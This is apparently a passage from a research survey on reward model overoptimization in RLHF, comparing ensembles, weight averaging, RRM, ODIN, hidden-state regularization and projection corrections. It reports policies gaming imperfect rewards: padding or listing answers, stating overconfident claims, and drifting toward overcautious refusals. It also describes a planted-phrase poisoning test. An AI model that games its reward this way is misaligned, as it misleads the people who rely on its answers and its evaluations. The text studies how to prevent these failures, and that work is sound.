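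They combined the scores by taking the mean, the median, the minimum, or the mean minus the standard deviation. Comparisons leave a constant undetermined in each reward model's scores. This is harmless in a single model, but when several are combined, the minimum may come from the model with the lowest constant. The researchers therefore added a small penalty during training that kept the two scores in each pair centered near zero.

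With the largest reward models and the mean score, the best of 64 summaries beat an ordinary summary from the same policy at these rates:

| Reward model used to choose | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Pretraining ensemble | 90.0% |
| Fine-tuning ensemble | 87.3% |
| Single reward model | 85.3% |

A still larger reward model judged these comparisons, but it was trained on the same preference data and so might share some of the errors. The researchers therefore also used PaLM 2, a language model that had not been trained on that data. Its judgments confirmed that pretraining ensembles had an advantage on summaries. On assistant answers, both kinds of ensemble beat single reward models but did not differ significantly from each other.

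Reinforcement learning moves the policy further and produced outright overoptimization. On the assistant task with the smallest reward models, lowering the KL penalty weight from 0.05 to 0.025 reduced the score that the larger reward model gave to policies trained on a single reward model from 1.03 to −0.35. With a pretraining ensemble, the score fell only from 1.75 to 1.22. The policies showed more overoptimization when PaLM 2 judged them than when the larger reward model did, which suggests that a judge trained on the same data as the policies' reward models misses some of it.

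### Errors that all members share

Eisenstein and colleagues also found that training made policies write more lists. On the assistant task, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data were lists. After training against a pretraining ensemble, about 50% of the policy's answers were lists. Three of the five ensemble members produced a similar increase when used alone.

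Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length during training and copied longer passages from the posts. Preferred summaries in the data were slightly longer than rejected ones, but much shorter than the policy's final summaries. Training for factual consistency instead made news summaries short and removed numbers from them. A vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong. All members of the ensemble rewarded these changes, so combining their scores did not prevent them.

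The summaries fit the usual explanation that a reward model exaggerates a weak correlation in its data, but the lists do not, because they were equally common among preferred and rejected answers. Lists may still have been more common in the preferred answers to certain kinds of prompts, which the overall shares would not show. A reward model can also extrapolate wrongly to answers unlike any in its data, even when the data contains no simple correlation. Checking a dataset for features that predict the label would not catch this kind of error in advance.

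According to Eisenstein and colleagues, the failure occurs because ensemble members can agree on a wrong score far from their training data. Near the data, members tend to disagree about borderline cases, which gives a useful warning. Farther away, they may all extrapolate in the same direction, and optimization can move the policy there.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, worked out how much shared errors limit an ensemble. If J reward models have errors of equal variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their mean error is

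σ² · (1/J + ρ · (J − 1)/J)

Averaging five reward models cuts the error variance to a fifth if their errors are independent, but only to 60% if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. At that correlation, no number of models can bring it below 50%. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that gains in the proxy reward carry over to the true reward if the two are close on the starting model's answers. Averaging can bring them closer by removing the errors specific to each model, but not the error the models share.

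Afrin and Shihab also proved that it is impossible to detect a shared error from the scores alone. Suppose five reward models all give an answer 7 points. The answer may deserve 7, or it may deserve 3, with all five models overrating it by 4. The scores and the amount of disagreement between models are the same in both cases, so only outside evidence of the answer's quality can distinguish the two cases.

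A program can check the final answer to a math problem, so accuracy can be measured separately from the reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a policy on grade-school problems, using the combined judgments of several language models as the reward. Accuracy improved at first, then declined while the reward continued to rise. The policy had learned patterns of reasoning that most judges endorsed even though the solutions were wrong. These judges were not necessarily reward models trained on preference pairs, but the failure is the same.

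### Penalizing disagreement

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, had reached a more optimistic conclusion two months earlier. They used Gao's design with a gold model of 7 billion parameters and ensembles of five that differed only in the fine-tuning seed. Besides the mean, they tested the lowest score in the ensemble and an uncertainty penalty:

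reward = mean of the scores − λ · variance of the scores

Suppose five reward models give one answer 2, 2, 2, 2 and 7 points, and all give another answer 2.5. The mean favors the first answer, 3 to 2.5, because of a single high score. Subtracting λ times the variance, with λ = 0.5, lowers the first answer's reward to 3 − 0.5 × 4 = 1, so the second answer wins. But if all five reward models wrongly give the first answer 7 points, the variance is zero and the penalty doesn't lower its reward.

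In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers, neither using the lowest score nor using the penalty led to overoptimization, even when the researchers flipped 25% of the training labels. Using the mean did lead to overoptimization with flipped labels. In reinforcement learning, the lowest score and the penalty each reduced overoptimization, but preventing it also required a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance.

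*Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024) reports a similar result for an ensemble that uses fewer computing resources because its members are small trainable additions to one shared model. In a summarization test, optimizing the mean score still led to significant overoptimization, and adding an uncertainty penalty eliminated it. The penalty may also keep the policy away from good but unfamiliar answers.

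Differences in design probably explain much of the contrast with Eisenstein's results. Coste and colleagues used the same gold model to train their reward models and to judge the outcome. If the gold model overrates lists, a policy that writes more lists scores well and the evaluation records no error. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences, added a judge that had not seen the data, and looked for specific changes in the answers. They also trained each policy roughly to convergence, while Coste and colleagues stopped after a fixed number of steps. Coste's optimistic results are good evidence that ensembles suppress errors specific to one member, but the design could easily miss errors that the gold model shares.

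### Averaging weights instead of scores

An ensemble of five reward models has to run all five to score each answer. In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) avoid this extra computation by combining the models into one. They fine-tune several reward models from one pretrained model, varying settings such as the learning rate and the order of the data. They then average each weight, a number that training adjusts, across the models.

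WARM can average the weights of its reward models because they are fine-tuned from the same pretrained model, which keeps their weights close enough that the average also performs well. Averaging the weights of unrelated networks usually produces a useless one. WARM therefore cannot combine models with different pretraining, the source of diversity that helped most in Eisenstein's experiments.

In a summarization test, a policy trained with WARM beat one trained with a single reward model in 79.4% of comparisons. The judge was the same kind of language model that had labeled the training data. Averaging more reward models, up to ten, raised the peak reward and delayed the later collapse but did not prevent it. WARM also reduces memorization of wrong labels, which matters less when the labels are correct.

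In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) compared these methods with a newer one. They copied parts of a language model into eight "experts", trained the experts together as a reward model, and then merged them into a single network. They trained 1.1-billion-parameter policies with this reward model, with WARM, and with four-member ensembles that used the mean score, the lowest score or an uncertainty penalty. The versions of the new method that used four or six specialized experts at a time generally led to higher gold scores than all the alternatives.

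The comparison is small, and the gold model was trained on the same preference data as the reward models it was used to evaluate. The reward models were also weak. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, where guessing would give 50% accuracy, the merged model with six experts reached 57.6%, the mean ensemble 55.0% and a single ordinary reward model 44.6%. With the merged models, the gold score still declined after its peak. With six experts, leaving them unmerged avoided most of that decline.

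## Can a reward model be made to ignore spurious features?

An ensemble keeps any error that all its members share, so researchers have also tried to prevent or remove errors in a single reward model. Some change the training data, some change what the reward model preserves during training, and some edit the finished model. These fixes reduce reliance on known spurious features such as length, but the policy may then exploit a different feature, and the usual tests would not reveal this.

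### Borrowing answers from other prompts

Singhal and colleagues balanced their data for length, but balancing only works for features that someone has already identified. In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) proposed a method that doesn't require identifying the features first. (RRM stands for robust reward model and is unrelated to the judge RRM-32B.) They assume that an answer's quality depends on the prompt, while length, bold type and stock phrases are properties of the answer alone. Moving an answer to another prompt leaves its length and formatting intact but usually makes it useless as a reply.

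For each prompt, the researchers take both the better and the worse answer from each of two other randomly chosen examples. Together with the prompt's own two answers, this gives six answers and 15 possible pairs, including the original. In eight of the new pairs, only one answer was written for the prompt, and it is labeled as better regardless of its length. In the other six, neither answer was written for the prompt, and the pair is labeled a tie.

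The ties resolve the ambiguity in the worked example, where the weights (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) on quality and length all fit the data equally well. Suppose two borrowed answers both have zero quality as replies to this prompt and differ by one unit of length. The loss for a tie is the average of the losses for the two possible labels, which is 0.693 for (2, 0), 0.813 for (1, 1) and 1.127 for (0, 2). Training therefore now favors (2, 0), the reward model that ignores length.

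Liu, Xiong and colleagues started with 700,000 preference pairs and added the new pairs that an ordinary reward model judged poorly, for 2.4 million in total. Average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%, with accuracy on difficult chat questions rising from 51.5% to 65.6% but accuracy on reasoning falling from 94.6% to 90.6%. The researchers also planted the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" in 10% of the preferred training answers. In best-of-n sampling, RRM picked answers that began with this phrase less often than the ordinary reward model did. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) also found the borrowed pairs effective, and obtained more robust reward models by training on answers designed to fool them.

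The borrowed pairs never contrast two answers that both fit the prompt, so a reward model could satisfy every added label and still let length affect its scores, but only for relevant answers. The proof that RRM removes spurious features relies on the assumption that such features are unrelated to the prompt, which excludes this case.

### Separate scores for length and quality

ODIN, which Chen, Zhu and colleagues proposed in 2024, targets length alone. The reward model has two output layers, or heads, whose scores add up to the total reward. Training pushes the length head's score to correlate with length and the quality head's score not to. Developers then discard the length head and use the quality head's score as the reward.

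Liu, Xiong and colleagues compared ODIN with RRM and an ordinary reward model. They used each model to score answers from the same starting policy, then trained that policy on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers with DPO, which adjusts a policy directly from preference pairs. The table shows how often the resulting policies beat GPT-4 on AlpacaEval. The length-controlled rate corrects for the judge's bias toward longer answers.

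| Reward model | Length-controlled win rate | Uncorrected win rate | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 33.5% | 41.1% | 2,416 |
| ODIN | 48.3% | 37.1% | 1,559 |
| RRM | 52.5% | 43.3% | 1,723 |

ODIN produced the shortest answers and had the lowest uncorrected win rate. The judge may have favored padded answers, but ODIN may also have removed useful content, since a quality score that does not correlate with length cannot reflect any real merit of longer answers.

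### Preserving pretrained features

A pretrained language model already represents much about the meaning of a text. A reward model's new output layer starts from random weights, and training it can distort these representations. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, therefore keep the original output layer alongside the new one. Both read the same internal representations, and training minimizes

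(1 − α) · preference loss + α · text-generation loss

In the simplest version, which was also the most stable, the text-generation loss trains the model to assign high probability to the preferred answers. The number α sets the balance between the two tasks.

The table shows the accuracy of 2-billion-parameter reward models on familiar data (Unified-Feedback) and on two unfamiliar datasets.

| Training pairs | Test data | Ordinary | Ensemble of three | With text-generation loss |
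|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | Unified-Feedback | 72.1% | 72.8% | 73.2% |
| 400,000 | HHH-Alignment | 73.4% | 76.8% | 79.8% |
| 400,000 | MT-Bench | 71.2% | 73.7% | 73.4% |
| 40,000 | Unified-Feedback | 68.8% | 69.9% | 71.5% |
| 40,000 | HHH-Alignment | 70.3% | 72.2% | 78.7% |
| 40,000 | MT-Bench | 69.1% | 71.1% | 73.0% |

The gains over an ordinary reward model are larger on unfamiliar data, as expected if the added loss preserves useful features. Freezing the pretrained features worked badly (63.8% accuracy on familiar data with 400,000 pairs), so the reward model needs to adapt them.

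A reward model that generalizes better may still rely on spurious features. On RewardBench's difficult chat questions, the small reward model trained on 400,000 pairs improved from 38.0% to 42.1%, which is still worse than guessing. In best-of-n sampling with up to 405 answers, a 7-billion-parameter version reached a gold score of about 1.5, against 0.5 for the ordinary reward model. However, the same gold model labeled the training data and scored the results, so this test, like the ensemble experiments of Coste and colleagues, cannot detect errors in the gold model's own scoring.

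### Removing a direction from a finished reward model

Fein and colleagues corrected the biases they had measured without retraining the reward models. A reward model represents an answer internally as a long list of numbers, its activations h, from which the last layer computes the score. To find the direction that encodes length, the researchers average the activations for wordy correct answers, subtract the average for concise correct answers and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction p, which they remove from every new answer's activations:

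h_new = h − (p · h)p

Suppose an answer has activations (3, 4) and the last layer weights them by (1, 0.5), for a score of 5. If p is (0, 1), the projection changes the activations to (3, 0) and the score to 3. The score no longer depends on anything the reward model encoded along p, including any useful information.

The length correction narrowed the gap between concise and wordy math answers for both DeBERTa and newer models, even though their biases ran in opposite directions. On RewardBench 2, the correlation between DeBERTa's scores and length fell from 0.61 to 0.07. After the hedging correction, the reward models still scored direct answers higher when they could identify the correct answer, but scored hedged answers higher when they could not. Correcting for answer order significantly reduced that bias in three of the five models. Correcting for all three biases together lowered average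 accuracy on RewardBench 2 only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

A full projection can remove too much. In a related test, Fein and colleagues measured how well a reward model's preferred confidence label (low, medium or high) tracked whether it could identify the correct answer. Fully removing the confidence directions raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B but cut it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B. Removing them at half strength left Skywork-Llama-8B's correlation at 0.35.

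The method failed for sycophancy because the direction for agreement overlaps with useful signals. Reducing agreement with wrong suggestions also reduced agreement with correct ones or caused other harm. The researchers expect model style to be hard to fix with a simple correction too, since it is entangled with content and may have several sources.

*HARVE* (2026) removes several directions at once and edits the last layer's weights w instead of the activations h. For a single direction p, the two edits give identical scores, because w · (h − (p · h)p) = (w − (p · w)p) · h. *HARVE* finds its directions from a small set of answer pairs, each matching a good answer with a deceptively high-scoring one. Across eight reward models, it improved robustness more than fine-tuning did and preserved general capability. Its analyses suggest that these failures span several internal dimensions, which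 may help explain why removing one direction is sometimes not enough.

### When the bias moves elsewhere

Two researchers who led the projection study have since challenged this whole approach. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, argue that removing one spurious feature from the reward can push the policy toward another. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO against a recent Skywork reward model and subtracted a length penalty:

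reward = reward model's score − λ · (number of tokens) / 100

They tried three values of λ, with four random seeds for each. They then tested the policies on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and on TriviaQA, where a model must produce the answer itself. For TriviaQA, the policies also had to state how confident they were.

| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
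| Average answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |

The penalty shortened answers as intended, but at λ = 8 the policy was also less accurate on TriviaQA and more confident, and its confidence was a poorer guide to which answers were correct. Checking only length and MMLU would have missed these problems. Training without the penalty did not cause them. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the penalty discourages hedging, which uses extra tokens and to which reward models already give lower scores.

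The strong penalty did harm, but the cause is less clear. Stated confidence exceeded accuracy by 24 percentage points without the penalty and by 43 points at λ = 8, and lower accuracy accounts for 15 of the additional 19 points. The penalty may have damaged the answers directly. The researchers did not test whether the policy had come to rely more on confidence to earn reward, and they did not count refusals. The experiment covers only one small policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts. Results also varied a lot between seeds, with a 95% confidence interval of 29% to 52% for TriviaQA accuracy at λ = 8.

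Other evidence makes substitution plausible. An independent audit of the same reward model found that it rewarded 10 of 17 suspected features that a language model judge disliked, including triple spaces between words and made-up quotations from officials. Lamparth and colleagues also cite experiments by Miao and colleagues (2025), in which policies trained with a length penalty still got worse late in training and drifted toward overcautious refusals, but Miao and colleagues did not measure whether the penalty had increased the refusals.

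### Why a fixed test set cannot settle the question

Developers usually check a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed from such a set can always show whether the correction removed a bias or moved it elsewhere, even if developers know the true reward of every answer. The effect of a correction depends on the policy that developers later optimize, and a fixed test set contains no information about that policy.

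Their proof constructs four cases. The true reward is quality, the original proxy reward is length + confidence + quality, and the correction removes length. All four cases use the same reward models, correction and test set, so every test score is the same. They differ only in how length correlates with confidence and quality across the starting policy's answers. The table shows a variant of the construction with a KL penalty coefficient of τ = 1. This variant reverses the sign of one correlation, so confidence rises where it falls in the original.

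| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Bias removed |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Improvement with a side effect |
| −0.5 | 0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 | Bias relocated |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The changes are differences between the policy optimized with the corrected reward and the one optimized with the original. Once the reward no longer favors longer answers, the policy writes shorter ones. If its shorter answers tend to be more confident, confidence rises, and if they tend to be worse, quality falls.

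The proof assumes that rewards are weighted sums of features, that the features are normally distributed, and that the policy reaches the exact optimum of the KL-penalized objective. The first two assumptions simplify the calculation, and Lamparth and colleagues say that the impossibility result does not depend on them. The result does depend on the test answers coming from a different distribution than the starting policy's answers. If the test answers came from the starting policy, testers who know τ could reweight them to predict the optimized policy's behavior, although the prediction would be unreliable if optimization favored answers that the starting policy rarely writes.

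The theorem also leaves room for fixed tests to be useful, because it shows only that they can fail. Lamparth and colleagues cite experiments by Wen and colleagues (2025) in which RewardBench accuracy had a correlation of 0.75 with the performance of best-of-n sampling and 0.61 with the results of reinforcement learning.

By a second theorem, testers can distinguish the four outcomes if they optimize one policy with the original reward and another with the corrected one, then compare the true reward and every spurious feature in the policies' answers. This is true almost by definition, since Lamparth and colleagues define the outcomes by these changes. They define redirection broadly, as any change in an untargeted spurious feature, even a decrease. Testers also need a trustworthy measure of true reward and a complete list of spurious features. With an incomplete list, they can only rule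 out substitution among the features they measured.

A reanalysis of a published correction shows the problem. Huang and colleagues (2025) estimate how reward varies with length across all prompts and subtract that trend. Across five reward models, this reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length on AlpacaEval from 0.32 to 0.04. But best-of-n sampling compares answers to the same prompt, and within prompts the four newer reward models favored shorter answers after the correction. Three of those four had a stronger length preference than before. The length-controlled win rate fell for two reward models and rose for two others.

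### Applying the test to the fixes

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on reducing such biases and found none that reported enough evidence to certify success. In five, true reward fell in at least one setting. In 12, the optimized policy reportedly improved, but the works did not track the other spurious features, which is required to certify success. The remaining 13 did not measure the change in the policy's true reward.

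RRM meets part of the standard. Its developers tested optimized policies and found that answers became shorter and won more often after correction for length, but they did not track confidence or sycophancy. The borrowed pairs give little protection against either, because a confident wrong answer or a flattering one can still fit the prompt. Lamparth and colleagues add that RRM's guarantee depends on its assumed causal diagram and on the rule that borrowed answers lose, which preference data cannot confirm. ODIN's tests did not track confidence or sycophancy either, and its low win rate before length correction means it may have overcorrected.

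Yang and colleagues also optimized policies, but their gold score is one model's rating of overall quality and would not show a change in a particular feature. Since their method targets no single feature, it may be less likely to replace reliance on one feature with reliance on another, though nobody has tested this.

Fein and colleagues tested projection by using the corrected reward models to select the best of 64 answers. The correlation between reward and length within prompts shrank from 0.10 to 0.04 on average, and the length-controlled win rate improved for four of the five models. Accuracy on math questions rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%. The researchers did not check whether the chosen answers had become more confident or sycophantic. Removing the length and hedging directions together would address the particular shift in the GRPO experiment, but they did not train a policy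 against the corrected rewards.
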